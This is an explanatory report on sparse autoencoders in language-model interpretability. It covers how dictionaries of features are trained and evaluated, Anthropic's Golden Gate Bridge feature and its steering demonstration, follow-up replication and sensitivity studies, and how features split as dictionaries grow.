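# Sparse Features in Language Models: Golden Gate Claude, Transcoders and What They Reveal About Concepts

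## How a sparse autoencoder breaks activations into features

A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model. It rewrites that activity as a sum of a few parts, called features, from a long list it has learned. Many features match something a person can name, such as text in Arabic script or the Golden Gate Bridge. The method belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the branch of AI research that studies a model's weights and internal numbers to try to work out how it produces its outputs. It took its present form in 2023, on very small models. A year later, *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly et al., 2024) applied it to Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model from Anthropic. A transcoder is a similar network that imitates one step of the model's computation instead of copying its internal state.

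Papers in this field often use "feature" both for the learned unit and for whatever in the model the unit is supposed to track. To keep the terms distinct, this report uses "feature" for the learned unit and "concept" for the human idea it may match. Each match needs to be checked individually.

### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A transformer, the type of network behind nearly all current language models, works on tokens, which are words, pieces of words, punctuation marks and, for some scripts, fragments of a single character. The model turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers) and passes it through a stack of layers. Later work on features mostly uses the description of this process in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021). Each token position has one running vector, the residual stream, and every layer reads from it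 and adds its result back in. After the last layer, the model converts the vector into a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and then converts the scores into probabilities for the next token.

Each layer has an attention half and an MLP (multilayer perceptron) half. Attention heads move information between positions by reading from the residual stream at one token and writing to the stream at another. The MLP processes each position separately. It multiplies the incoming vector by a matrix to get a longer vector, applies a simple nonlinear function to each entry, and multiplies the result by a second matrix to get the vector it adds to the stream. A common choice of function is the ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. Each entry in the longer vector is a neuron. An activation is the vector the model computes at one of these places for one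 token, and the word also means how strongly a single neuron or feature fires.

The residual stream has hundreds of dimensions in a small model and up to tens of thousands in a large one, but a single MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. Elhage and colleagues calculate that halfway through a 50-layer model, the neurons in the earlier layers outnumber the stream's dimensions by a hundred to one, and all of their output has to share the same vector. The stream's individual coordinates also have no particular meaning, because one could rotate the whole space, adjust the matrices to match, and get a model with identical behaviour. Neurons are different because the nonlinear function acts on each one separately, which gave researchers some reason to hope that single neurons would be readable.

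### Why single neurons proved hard to read

Some neurons are easy to interpret, but most neurons in language models are not. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that fires for academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Such a neuron is polysemantic, meaning it responds to several unrelated things, so a reader learns very little from knowing that it is active.

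The standard explanation combines two hypotheses. The linear representation hypothesis is that a model represents a concept as a direction in its activation space. If concepts with directions $w_1, w_2, \ldots$ are present with strengths $a_1, a_2, \ldots$, the activation is the sum $a_1 w_1 + a_2 w_2 + \ldots$. The best-known evidence is arithmetic on word vectors, where "king" minus "man" plus "woman" gives roughly "queen". The superposition hypothesis is that a model has more of these directions than its activation space has dimensions. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a recent review, writes this as $m \gg d$, for $m$ features and $d$ dimensions.

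*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) explains how this is possible. A space of $d$ dimensions has room for only $d$ directions at right angles to one another, but the number of directions at *almost* right angles grows exponentially with $d$. Because these directions overlap slightly, an active concept also produces a little activity along the directions of other concepts, which is called interference. If most concepts are absent from most text, interference is rare, and a function like the ReLU can filter it out when it is small. To test whether networks learn to store concepts this way, the researchers trained tiny ones to represent five artificial concepts in two dimensions. When the concepts were present most of the time, the network kept the two most important and dropped the rest. At 80% sparsity (each concept absent four times in five), it stored four of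 them, as two pairs of opposites. At 90%, it stored all five, in a pentagon. If the MLP layers of real models do something similar, a polysemantic neuron is an axis that partly lines up with the directions of several unrelated concepts.

That result comes from toy networks, and the researchers behind it said it was very unclear how much carries over to real ones. Neurons can also become polysemantic without superposition, as a small calculation by Bricken and colleagues shows. Suppose a neuron is either on or off, and there are four equally common contexts, A, B, C and D, each with its own correct next token. If the neuron fires only for A, the model is certain a quarter of the time and guesses among three tokens otherwise, for an average loss of $\tfrac{3}{4}\ln 3 \approx 0.82$. If it fires for both A and B, the model always guesses between two tokens, and the loss is $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$.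 Training to predict text therefore favours the neuron that fires for two contexts, even without superposition. The team had also trained models whose activations were so sparse that superposition could not occur, and still got polysemantic neurons.

This matters for two later disputes. *Understanding AI from the Inside* attributes superposition to permissive architectures, which suggests removing it by changing the architecture, but the calculation suggests that this would not by itself make neurons readable. The calculation also means that polysemantic neurons are fairly weak evidence for superposition. The superposition account was challenged more directly when Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) argued in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* that neurons are a better unit of analysis than most researchers had assumed. In 2023, however, superposition was the working assumption, and it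 suggested leaving the model as it is and searching its activations for the hidden directions.

### The encoder, the decoder and the loss

The researcher picks one place in a trained model, records the activation there for a great many tokens (8 billion, in the work of Bricken and colleagues), and trains a second network to copy each activation from its input to its output. The second network's hidden layer can be far wider than the activation, but copying is hard because only a few of the layer's units may be on for any one token.

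For an activation $x$, the encoder computes how strongly each feature fires:

$$f(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b)$$

The decoder rebuilds the activation as a weighted sum:

$$\hat{x} = b_{\text{dec}} + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i$$

And training minimises, on average over the recorded activations,

$$L = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(x)$$

Row $i$ of $W_{\text{enc}}$ is the direction along which the encoder measures the activation to compute $f_i$. The vector $d_i$ is the direction that feature $i$ adds to the copy, and this is what people usually mean by "the feature's direction". The full set of features is called the dictionary. The first term of the loss is smaller when the copy is more accurate. The second, the L1 penalty, grows with total feature activity, and $\lambda$ sets its weight relative to the first. If the length of $d_i$ were unconstrained, halving every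 $f_i$ and doubling the length of every $d_i$ would halve the penalty without changing the copy. Researchers therefore either fix the length of each $d_i$ at one or multiply each $f_i$ in the penalty by the length of its $d_i$.

The training data contain no labels and no information about how the model's later layers use the vector. Bricken and colleagues therefore argue that if a feature that fires on Arabic text also makes the model write Arabic, this effect cannot be an artefact of the training objective, which never involved the model's output.

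Recovering a long list of feature strengths from a shorter activation vector means solving for more unknowns than there are equations, which normally has no unique answer. If nearly all the unknowns are zero, there often is a unique answer; mathematicians call this compressed sensing. Finding the exact answer is still computationally intractable in general, and the autoencoder only approximates it, with a single matrix multiplication and a ReLU. Bricken and colleagues consider this weakness partly an advantage, because a stronger solver might find directions that the model itself cannot extract, whereas the autoencoder is about as powerful as one of the model's own MLP layers.

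### Three features in two dimensions

A case small enough to do by hand shows both why this works and where it goes wrong. Take a plane and three directions of length one, at 0, 120 and 240 degrees:

$$d_1 = (1,\,0), \quad d_2 = \left(-\tfrac{1}{2},\, \tfrac{\sqrt{3}}{2}\right), \quad d_3 = \left(-\tfrac{1}{2},\, -\tfrac{\sqrt{3}}{2}\right)$$

The dot product of any two of them is $-\tfrac{1}{2}$. Let the encoder's rows equal these directions, and leave out the biases.

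| Activation $x$ | Readings before the ReLU | Features $f$ | Copy $\hat{x}$ | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $2d_1$ | 2, −1, −1 | 2, 0, 0 | $2d_1$ | 0 |
| $d_1 + d_2$ | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 | $\tfrac{1}{2}(d_1 + d_2)$ | 0.25 |
| $d_1 + d_2 + d_3$ | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the first row, only one concept is present, at strength 2. The other two features each read −1, and the ReLU sets both to zero, so the copy is exact even though three features share two dimensions.

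In the second row, two concepts are present at strength 1. Each feature gets 1 from its own direction and $-\tfrac{1}{2}$ from the other, so both fire at 0.5. The right features are on, but at half the right strength, so the copy is half of $x$. Since $x$ has length 1, the squared error is 0.25. The error comes from interference, which occurs because the encoder measures each feature along a direction that the other one also affects. The decoder would have rebuilt $x$ perfectly from strengths of 1 and 1. Doubling the encoder weights would fix this row, but then $2d_1$ in the first row would come back as $4d_1$.

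The third row is the worst of the rows, although it looks perfect. The three directions cancel, so when all three concepts are present, the activation is the zero vector, just as it is when none are. No autoencoder could distinguish these two cases, so superposition only works for concepts that rarely occur together.

Two features interfere less in real activation spaces, which have many more dimensions. If their directions have dot product $c$ and both are active at strength 1, each gets a reading of $1 + c$, and the squared error is a fraction $c^2$ of the squared length of $x$. That is 25% in the plane above, but 0.25% for a dot product of 0.05. The problem in high dimensions is that a great many other features get small positive readings from the same activation, and a plain ReLU lets them all through. Training can push the bias $b$ below zero to remove these readings, but this also lowers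 the readings of features that are actually present.

The L1 penalty is meant to limit the number of active features, but it has the similar side effect of shrinking the activations of features that should be active. For $x = 2d_1$, if the first feature fires at strength $a$, the loss is $(2-a)^2 + \lambda a$, which is smallest at $a = 2 - \lambda/2$ rather than at 2.

Two newer designs avoid this. The TopK autoencoder of Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, keeps the $k$ largest readings on each token, sets the rest to zero and needs no penalty. The JumpReLU autoencoder of Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, learns a threshold for each feature, passes readings above it unchanged and sets the rest to zero. It penalises the number of active features rather than their size. On Google's Gemma 2 9B, JumpReLU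 copied activations at least as well as TopK for the same number of active features. Both designs still require choosing how sparse the dictionary should be, and the choice can matter a lot. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies, Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) cite a synthetic test with 128 known directions. TopK recovered 98.4% of them with $k$ at 20 and 23.4% with $k$ at 50. Recovery can't be measured this way in a language model, because its true directions are unknown.

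### Measuring a dictionary

So researchers use indirect measures. The simplest is the number of active features per token, which papers write as $L_0$. Another is variance explained, which compares the squared error of the copy with the squared error from always guessing the average activation. If the copy's error is 30% as large, the dictionary explains 70% of the variance. Some papers instead report the remaining 30%, as "fraction of variance unexplained". Using fewer active features generally lowers the variance explained.

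A sparse autoencoder can reconstruct activations accurately with few active features without learning a useful dictionary. Gao and colleagues point out that an infinitely wide autoencoder could assign a separate feature to every possible activation. It would reconstruct each activation perfectly with one active feature per token, but its features would explain nothing.

Wide dictionaries can also waste computation on dead features, which never fire over a long sample of text, often 10 million tokens. Gao and colleagues found that up to 90% of features were dead without countermeasures. With a better starting point and an extra training term, they reduced this to 7% in a dictionary of 16 million features for GPT-4.

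None of this measures whether the copy preserves what the model *uses*. An error that is small in squared distance may fall exactly where later layers are sensitive. The test is to run the model twice on the same text, the second time with $\hat{x}$ in place of $x$, and compare the predictions. The usual yardstick is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

$$D_{\text{KL}}(P \,\Vert\, Q) = \sum_t P(t) \ln \frac{P(t)}{Q(t)},$$

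where $P(t)$ and $Q(t)$ are the probabilities that the original and the altered model give to token $t$. It is zero when the two agree completely. If the original gives two candidate tokens 90% and 10%, and the altered model gives them 60% and 40%, the divergence is about 0.23. The same measure works for any other alteration, such as switching one feature off.

Some papers instead report "loss recovered", the share of the damage from deleting the activation that is avoided by substituting the copy. This figure can make a copy seem better than it is, because deleting the residual stream damages a model so badly that almost any copy looks good by comparison. The GPT-4 dictionary scores 98.2%, but Gao and colleagues calculated that GPT-4 with the copy in place predicts text only as well as a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's computation.

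### The first dictionaries

Two groups published the method within weeks of each other in the autumn of 2023. In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) worked mainly on the residual streams of two small open models, Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M. Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic studied a one-layer transformer with 512 neurons, focusing on one dictionary of 4,096 features, of which 168 were dead and another 292 almost never fired. The dictionary recovered 79% of the loss.

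The Anthropic team's main example is a feature for Arabic script. Only 0.13% of the tokens in the training text are in that script, but they make up 81% of the tokens on which the feature fires. When the researchers set the feature to zero (an ablation), the model became worse at predicting Arabic tokens. When they held it at its highest observed value while the model wrote (an early form of steering), the model produced Arabic script. A second model, which differed only in its random starting point, had a feature whose activity correlated with the first feature's at 0.91. No single neuron matched this feature. The researchers searched each neuron's top 20 examples and found only one Arabic text.

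The team says it picked this feature because it was easy to test. For a broader view, one team member rated a sample of features and neurons without knowing which was which. The median score was 12 for features and 0 for neurons, where 0 meant that he could not form a hypothesis. The study was small, with one rater and 162 units, but the gap is wide. In the early layers, the features that Cunningham and colleagues found scored well above directions chosen by older methods. By layer 4 they were about level with one of those methods, and in the last layer they were hardly better than the alternatives. Cunningham and colleagues suspected that part of the decline came from their scoring method, which is based on what makes a feature fire and ignores its effect on the output.

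### How a feature gets its name

A feature comes out of training as a number and a direction. To name it, a researcher searches a large body of text for the passages where it fires most strongly, reads them, and writes down what they have in common.

When there are thousands of features to label, researchers use another language model to do it. Cunningham and colleagues used a procedure that OpenAI researchers had devised for neurons. A language model reads samples of text on which the feature fires and writes a description. Then, given only that description and new text, it predicts where and how strongly the feature will fire. The label's score is the correlation between these predictions and the true activations. The first five features in one of their dictionaries, an unselected sample, give a fair idea of the results. "Parts of individual names, especially last names" scored 0.33, a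 label about the letter W scored 0.55, one about the number 5 scored 0.57, and "legal terms and court case references" scored 0.19. "Actions performed by a subject or object" scored −0.11, so that label was no help in predicting the feature's activations.

A high score can mislead as well. Gao and colleagues describe a feature that fires at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". The label "stop" got a good score because it covers every case where the feature fires, and random test passages seldom contain the other uses of "stop" that would show the label is too broad. They expect this problem to get worse as dictionaries grow and features become more specific.

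Looking only at the strongest examples causes a different mistake, because many polysemantic neurons seem to respond to just one thing when they activate most strongly. Bricken and colleagues therefore sampled examples evenly across the whole range of activations, and found that even the Arabic feature was less specific at the weaker end. Arabic script accounts for 98% of its strongest activations but only 25% of its weakest. The feature also doesn't fire on the prefix "al-", the Arabic definite article, where another feature fires instead, so "Arabic script" is a useful label but not strictly accurate.

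High average interpretability scores are not yet evidence that a dictionary's features reflect anything the model learned. Bricken and colleagues shuffled their model's weights at random, trained a dictionary on the result, and could interpret only the features for single tokens, which suggested that the other interpretable features depended on training. But Lamsiyah and colleagues describe later comparisons in which dictionaries for randomised and trained models got similar overall interpretability scores in several settings. Ablation and steering provide stronger evidence that features reflect what the model learned.

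Lamsiyah and colleagues treat every description of a feature as a hypothesis about its behaviour, and they rank the evidence for it. A label has weak support if it rests on selected top-activating examples. It has stronger support if it predicts the feature's activity on unseen text, both where the feature should fire and where it should not. The hardest test uses text that resembles the concept but isn't about it. For a feature labelled "Golden Gate Bridge", that means passages about other suspension bridges and about the rest of San Francisco.

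## Golden Gate Claude: finding one feature and turning it up

The Golden Gate Bridge feature comes from Claude 3 Sonnet, the medium-sized model Anthropic released in March 2024. Researchers did not know whether the method would work on a model that large until Templeton and colleagues published their results on 21 May 2024. They found millions of features, including one that fires on mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge. When they held that feature at a very high value, the model claimed to be the bridge.

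### Three dictionaries for one layer

The team recorded activations from the residual stream halfway through the model. The stream is narrower than an MLP layer, so training a dictionary on it takes less compute, and they expected the middle of the model to contain abstract concepts. They also wanted to reduce what they call cross-layer superposition, in which several layers each compute part of a concept. This can happen because nothing in a language model's training confines a concept to one layer. A dictionary trained on the residual stream can pick up the combined result of the earlier layers, but it misses whatever later layers add.

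The autoencoders had the standard design, with a ReLU and an L1 penalty. Their training data was text similar to what Claude itself had learned from, without any images or any conversations in Claude's chat format. The team trained dictionaries of three sizes:

| Dictionary | Features | Dead | Live features (approx.) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1M | 1,048,576 | 2% | 1.0 million |
| 4M | 4,194,304 | 35% | 2.7 million |
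| 34M | 33,554,432 | 65% | 12 million |

In all three dictionaries, fewer than 300 features were active on an average token, and the copy explained at least 65% of the variance. So in the largest dictionary, fewer than one feature in 100,000 contributes to the copy of an average token.

Some of the dead features may be very rare rather than dead, but the team expected better training to reduce their number. The much lower share of dead features in the GPT-4 dictionary suggests they were right. Going from 4 million to 34 million features made the dictionary about eight times larger but gave only about four times as many live features.

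The team had no direct measure of a dictionary's quality, so they used the training loss instead. Dictionaries with a lower loss tended to have more interpretable features, and the loss fell predictably as the team used more computation. They used this trend to decide how long to train the largest dictionary, but said they had little confidence that the loss was the best thing to optimise.

They also checked whether the features merely duplicated single neurons from earlier layers. For a random subset of features in the 1M dictionary, they computed the correlation with every neuron in the preceding layers. For 82% of these features, no neuron had a correlation above 0.3, and the pairs that the team inspected by hand had almost nothing in common. This suggests that most of the features aren't copies of single neurons, though they aren't independent of them either, since a correlation of 0.3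 is still far more than one would expect by chance over a large sample of tokens.

### What fires on the word "Bridge"

Nobody can read through 34 million features. The team's main way of finding a particular one was to give the model a short prompt about a concept and list the features that fired most strongly on a chosen token. On the word "Bridge" in "The Golden Gate Bridge", the top five in the largest dictionary were:

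1. feature 34M/31164353, which fires on references to the Golden Gate Bridge;
2. a feature for the word "bridge" in several languages;
3. a feature for words in phrases that involve "Golden Gate";
4. a feature for the word "Bridge" in the names of specific bridges, including the German "Königin-Luise-Brücke";
5. a feature for the names of landmarks, such as Machu Picchu and Times Square.

No single feature stands for this token. Its reconstructed activation is a sum of these five features and many weaker ones. Some track the word, others track the thing it refers to, and they overlap. If someone deleted the first feature, the other four would still indicate a famous bridge with "Golden Gate" in its name. Feature 34M/31164353 is "the" Golden Gate Bridge feature in the sense that it matches the bridge most closely, but the model also has other ways of representing the bridge.

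Templeton and colleagues took the first sentence of the Wikipedia article on the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages, including Chinese, Japanese, Korean, Russian, Vietnamese and Greek, and removed any English in parentheses. In every example, 34M/31164353 had the highest average activation of all the features. So it can't be a detector for the English words, although all of these sentences name the bridge in some way.

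The feature also fires on photographs of the bridge. Claude 3 Sonnet accepts images as well as text, and both pass through the same residual stream. Some features fire strongly on almost any image, so the team excluded every feature that was also active on a picture of Taylor Swift. The strongest remaining feature on a picture of the bridge was the Golden Gate Bridge feature, 34M/31164353. The next two were for places and phone numbers in San Francisco, and the fourth was for descriptions of landmarks and nature trails.

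I think the image result is better evidence about Claude than the language result, because the autoencoder was never trained on activations from images.

The overlap between pictures and text must therefore come from Claude, which represents both along a shared direction. However, the team tested only a few images and picked them by hand.

### Specificity, and the weak activations

A feature labeled "Golden Gate Bridge" may fire when the bridge is absent or fail to fire when it is present. Templeton and colleagues use "specificity" for how reliably the concept is present when the feature fires, and "sensitivity" for how reliably the feature fires when the concept is present. Machine learning researchers usually call these precision and recall, and medical statistics uses "specificity" for something else. Suppose a collection contains 190 passages about the bridge, and a feature fires on 100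 passages, 95 of them about the bridge. The feature's specificity is 95%, and its sensitivity is 50%.

To measure specificity, the team took about 1,000 activations of the feature and had a larger model, Claude 3 Opus, compare each one with the proposed label. Opus scored them on this scale:

| Score | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 0 | The label is irrelevant to the whole passage |
| 1 | It is related to the passage, but only vaguely or not near the token where the feature fires |
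| 2 | It is loosely related to that token, or related to the text around it |
| 3 | It cleanly identifies the text on which the feature fires |

Nearly all of the feature's strongest activations were on references to the Golden Gate Bridge. Weaker activations scored lower on how well they matched that label. At lower strengths, the feature also fires on other San Francisco landmarks, similar bridges and other monuments.

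The team lists several possible reasons. Claude might use the strength of an activation to represent how likely the concept is to be present, or how central an example is. The autoencoder might separate concepts imperfectly, or directions that are not quite orthogonal might interfere with each other. The label might also be slightly wrong in a way that only shows at low strengths. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations. This matters because weak activations are part of the concept if Claude uses them to represent "something like the Golden Gate Bridge", but they are noise if they come from interference.

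Most of a feature's activations are weak, and on one reading of the team's plot, Opus scored the typical activation of this feature as irrelevant to the bridge. If so, a name based on the strongest examples describes only a small and unusual part of what the feature does.

Templeton and colleagues reply that the largest activations have the most impact on the model's behaviour. They add that rounding small activations down to zero improves specificity, often without making the copy much worse. How far this answers the objection depends on how an activation's effect grows with its strength. Suppose 90 activations have strength 0.1 and 10 have strength 1. If the effect is proportional to strength, the ten strong ones account for 53% of the total, leaving nearly half to activations the label doesn't fit. If it grows with the square of the strength, as the squared length of the feature's contribution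 does, they account for 92%. The reply is plausible, but the team would need to measure the effect of the weak activations to confirm it.

### How to turn a feature up

To steer the model, the team splits the residual stream activation $x$ into the autoencoder's copy $\hat{x}$ and the error $e$ that the copy leaves out:

$$x = \hat{x} + e$$

They then change one feature's strength in the copy from its current value $f$ to a target value $t$, and leave the other features and the error alone. If $d$ is the feature's direction, scaled to length one, the new activation is

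$$x' = \hat{x} + (t - f)\,d + e = x + (t - f)\,d$$

The copy and the error add up to the original activation, so the only change is a push along $d$. The copy alone omits up to 35% of the variance, so replacing $x$ with an edited copy would have damaged the model in many ways unrelated to the bridge.

The team measures the target $t$ in multiples of the highest activation that the feature reached on the autoencoder's training data. If that maximum is 1 and the target is 10, the procedure adds $10d$ on a word in a cake recipe, where the feature is inactive, and $9.1d$ on a word where the feature is already at 0.9. Researchers call this clamping because it sets the feature to the same strength at every token position. The remaining layers then run as usual, and the model's weights don't change.

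With the bridge feature at 10 times its maximum, Claude began to identify itself as the Golden Gate Bridge. In an example from Anthropic's public summary of the research, Claude was asked, "what is your physical form?" It usually answered that it had no physical form because it was an AI model, but with the feature clamped it answered, "I am the Golden Gate Bridge".

This experiment tests the label. The team chose it by looking at texts where the feature is active, then turned the feature up in conversations where it would normally have been inactive. The effect matched the label. A feature could in principle respond reliably to bridges and have no effect on anything, but the experiment rules that out for this feature.

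Templeton and colleagues typically had to set a feature beyond its observed range to get interesting results. They suspect this is because they changed one feature at a time, whereas in ordinary text several related features would be active together. At around 100 times a feature's observed maximum, the model typically broke down and, for example, repeated one token indefinitely.

### Twenty-four hours in public

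Later that week, Anthropic released a version of the model with the feature turned up, called Golden Gate Claude, on claude.ai. Anyone could talk to it by clicking a bridge logo beside the chat. The company presented it as a research demonstration, warned that it might behave in unexpected and even jarring ways, and took it down after 24 hours.

The model brought up the bridge in reply to most questions. When users asked how to spend $10, it recommended driving across the bridge and paying the toll. When asked for a love story, it wrote about a car that couldn't wait to cross its beloved bridge on a foggy day. In *Golden Gate Claude*, the software developer Simon Willison reported asking it for pet pelican names. Its first suggestion was "Golden Gate", on the grounds that the name suited the bird's "striking orange color and beautiful suspension cables".

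Unlike the answer about physical form, the pelican answer shows that Claude could still follow a request and hold a conversation. The bridge had displaced much of the content, but the reply gave a name and a reason for it in grammatical English.

Anthropic stressed that it had neither told the model to play a part nor trained it on additional data, and called the intervention "a precise, surgical change" to the model's activations. The change is precise in that it moves the activations along one known direction, but it is less precise in extent, because clamping applies it to every token of every conversation, while the feature normally fires on only a tiny fraction of tokens.

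### Does Claude normally use the feature this way?

Anthropic concluded from its steering experiments that features "causally shape the model's behavior", and that they are likely to be a faithful part of how the model represents the world. The experiments support the causal claim in a limited sense, because pushing the activation along a feature's direction changes the output, but the claim about representation needs more evidence.

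Claude's earlier layers produce activity along the direction $d$ when the text is about the bridge, and its later layers produce text about the bridge when that activity is very high. This doesn't show that the later layers rely on the feature at its ordinary strength when Claude reads an ordinary sentence about the bridge. They might rely mostly on the other features that fire on the same word.

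Large pushes also make interference worse. Suppose another direction has a dot product of 0.05 with $d$. When the bridge feature is at its normal maximum of 1, it adds 0.05 to the reading along that direction, which is probably too little to matter. At 10 times the maximum, it adds 0.5. The same happens along every direction that overlaps with $d$, so some of Golden Gate Claude's behaviour may come from neighbouring features. Since the nearest features in the dictionary concern other places in San Francisco, their effects would be hard to distinguish from those of the bridge feature.

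Ablation is a better test of how the model normally uses a feature, because it removes a feature that the model has activated by itself. Templeton and colleagues report such tests for other features. In one, they gave Claude the unfinished sentence "Fact: The capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball is", which it correctly completes with "Sacramento". They set each active feature in the 1M dictionary to zero, one at a time, and measured how much this reduced the model's preference for "Sacramento" over "Albany". The five features with the largest effects were for Kobe Bryant, California, capitals, Los Angeles and the Los Angeles Lakers, the team he played for.

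These are plausible steps on the way to the answer, and a second prompt supports that reading. When the model had to name the biggest rival of Bryant's team (Boston), the features for Bryant and the Lakers again had the largest effects. Those for California and Los Angeles had little effect, which makes sense because the state is irrelevant here. The researchers admit that the example is somewhat cherry-picked. On some other prompts, the features with the largest effects mostly reflected the input or the output and revealed no interesting steps in between.

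The same experiments complicate the claim that strong activations matter most. The Lakers feature was the 70th most active on the first prompt, and the California feature was the 97th. Across this prompt and one other, the correlation between how strongly a feature fired and how much ablating it changed the output was only 0.12. A given feature may still have more influence when it fires strongly than when it fires weakly, but a list of the most active features, like the one for the word "Bridge", is a poor guide to which features the model is using.

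### An attempt to repeat it

Claude 3 Sonnet is proprietary, so outsiders can't repeat the original experiment. In *The Eiffel Tower Llama*, Louapre (2025) tried the closest equivalent on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a small open model from Meta. He found a feature for the Eiffel Tower in layer 15 of 32, with a highest recorded activation of 4.77. He first used it to steer the model by hand on Neuronpedia, a website for exploring public dictionaries of features.

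Steering was harder than the Claude demonstration suggests. At a strength of 8, the model answered "Who are you?" well, claiming to be a large metal structure, but at 11 it produced repetitive gibberish. When he asked for business ideas, 8 had no obvious effect and at 11 the model clearly mentioned the Eiffel Tower, so no single setting worked for both prompts. Anthropic had used strengths of 5 to 10 times the maximum, which would be about 25 to 50 here, but almost anything above 20 produced gibberish.

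Louapre found it unclear why Claude could tolerate such high values. Part of the explanation may be that they are multiples of the feature's own maximum, which don't show how large the push is compared with the whole activation. If the bridge feature's maximum is small relative to the length of Claude's residual stream vector, 10 times that maximum could still be a moderate push. Louapre's best results came from a push about half the typical length of the activation vector, but Templeton and colleagues don't give the corresponding figure for Claude. The size of the model or the choice of feature could also matter.

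He also tested something close to the team's explanation for needing such high values, which was that related features were missing. If that were the problem, turning up several related features together should work better. Steering several Eiffel Tower features at once was only marginally better than steering one well-chosen feature. This counts somewhat against the explanation, although features for the same landmark may not be the ones that are active alongside a landmark feature in ordinary text. He also found that clamping the feature to a fixed value, as Anthropic did, worked better than adding a fixed amount to it.

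### Sensitivity, the part that was hard to measure

None of this shows how often the bridge feature fails to activate when it should. The 0-to-3 scale can't detect these misses because Opus only scored passages on which the feature was active. Templeton and colleagues say they had difficulty measuring sensitivity rigorously at scale. Doing so requires an unbiased sample of text about the concept, which is hard to generate. And if the feature represents something narrower than its label, it will miss many of those texts even when it works perfectly. They used the Wikipedia sentences as a basic check and left the rest to later work.

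Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, avoid the second difficulty by not using labels. For each feature, they show GPT-4.1-mini 15 short passages on which the feature fires and ask for ten new passages of the same kind. The feature's sensitivity is the fraction of the new passages on which it fires. A low score can't be due to an inaccurate description, because the prompt doesn't include one. When they added automatically generated descriptions in early trials, the new passages activated the features less often, apparently because many descriptions were too broad.

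They applied this to a public dictionary of about 1 million features for Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model. They sampled 10,000 features and kept the 2,061 that fired often enough and still fired when the passages were cut short. Most of these scored well. Of the 1,347 with high interpretability scores, 82 fired on no more than half of the new passages, including 23 that fired on no more than a fifth.

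To check whether the language model had written bad passages, the researchers showed people 62 new passages that had failed to activate their feature, mixed with real activating passages and unrelated ones, without saying which were which. The judges rated 79% of the failed passages as indistinguishable from the feature's real examples, compared with 83% of the passages that did activate it. So the features failed to activate on text that human readers thought belonged with the rest.

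Tian and colleagues say that many interpretable features have poor sensitivity. The 82 features are only 6% of the interpretable ones, which is fairly reassuring for anyone who picks a feature by its label. However, the true share could be higher, because the filter had already removed nearly four fifths of the sample and, as they acknowledge, may favour simpler features.

Their result on dictionary size is more worrying for the Claude work. Average sensitivity fell as dictionaries got wider. This held for the large Gemma dictionaries, which ranged from 65,000 to 1 million features, and across seven types of sparse autoencoder. The Golden Gate feature comes from a dictionary about 34 times as wide as the largest one they tested. It fired on every Wikipedia sentence, so it may well be sensitive, but those sentences all name the bridge. A harder test would use passages that describe the bridge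 without naming it.

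## The San Francisco features: how concepts divide as the dictionary grows

The 1M dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet has one feature for San Francisco. Templeton and colleagues found two narrower features in its place in the 4M dictionary and eleven in the 34M dictionary. All three dictionaries reconstruct activations from the same layer of the same model, so the difference comes from the dictionaries, not from Claude. Bricken and colleagues had already seen this in their one-layer model and called it feature splitting. Their feature for base64, a way of writing data as plain text, became three features in a larger dictionary.

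The team matched features across dictionaries by comparing their directions. Features with closer directions tend to be more related. Features for Lake Tahoe and Yosemite are further from the Golden Gate Bridge feature than those for other places in San Francisco, and features for tourist attractions elsewhere, such as the Isle of Skye, are further still. The narrower San Francisco features point in nearly the same direction as the broad one they replace.

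Other features in the larger dictionaries have no counterpart in the smaller ones. The 4M and 34M dictionaries contain a group of earthquake features, but the nearest features in the 1M dictionary seem unrelated to earthquakes. So a larger dictionary both divides the concepts a smaller one covered and adds concepts it missed.

### Which concepts get a feature

Even the largest dictionary misses many concepts that Claude knows. To look for a concept, Templeton and colleagues took the five features that fired most strongly on its name, as they had for the word "Bridge". Claude labeled each feature, and a human judge decided whether any of the labels referred specifically to the concept. Claude 3 Sonnet can list all the London boroughs and name tens of streets in many of them, but the team found features in the 34M dictionary for only about 60% of the boroughs. The true share could be somewhat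 higher, since this search misses any borough feature that ranks sixth or lower on the borough's name.

Whether a concept has a feature depends heavily on how often the training text mentions it. Chemical elements that are mentioned often nearly always have one, while rarely mentioned elements usually don't. The team tested 100 to 200 single-word concepts in each of four categories: elements, cities, animals and foods. In every dictionary, a concept had an even chance of getting its own feature when its frequency was slightly below one divided by the number of live features. That is about one mention per million tokens for the 1M dictionary, and one per 12 million for the 34M dictionary, which has about 12 million live features.

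By this rule, a concept that appears once in a billion tokens needs a dictionary with roughly a billion live features, about 83 times as many as the 34M dictionary has. If 65% of the features were dead, as in the 34M dictionary, the full dictionary would need nearly 3 billion. If a concept must appear a fixed number of times in the training data before the autoencoder learns a feature for it, the number of training tokens would also have to grow 83-fold. These estimates extrapolate far from three dictionaries whose live features differ only by a factor of 12.

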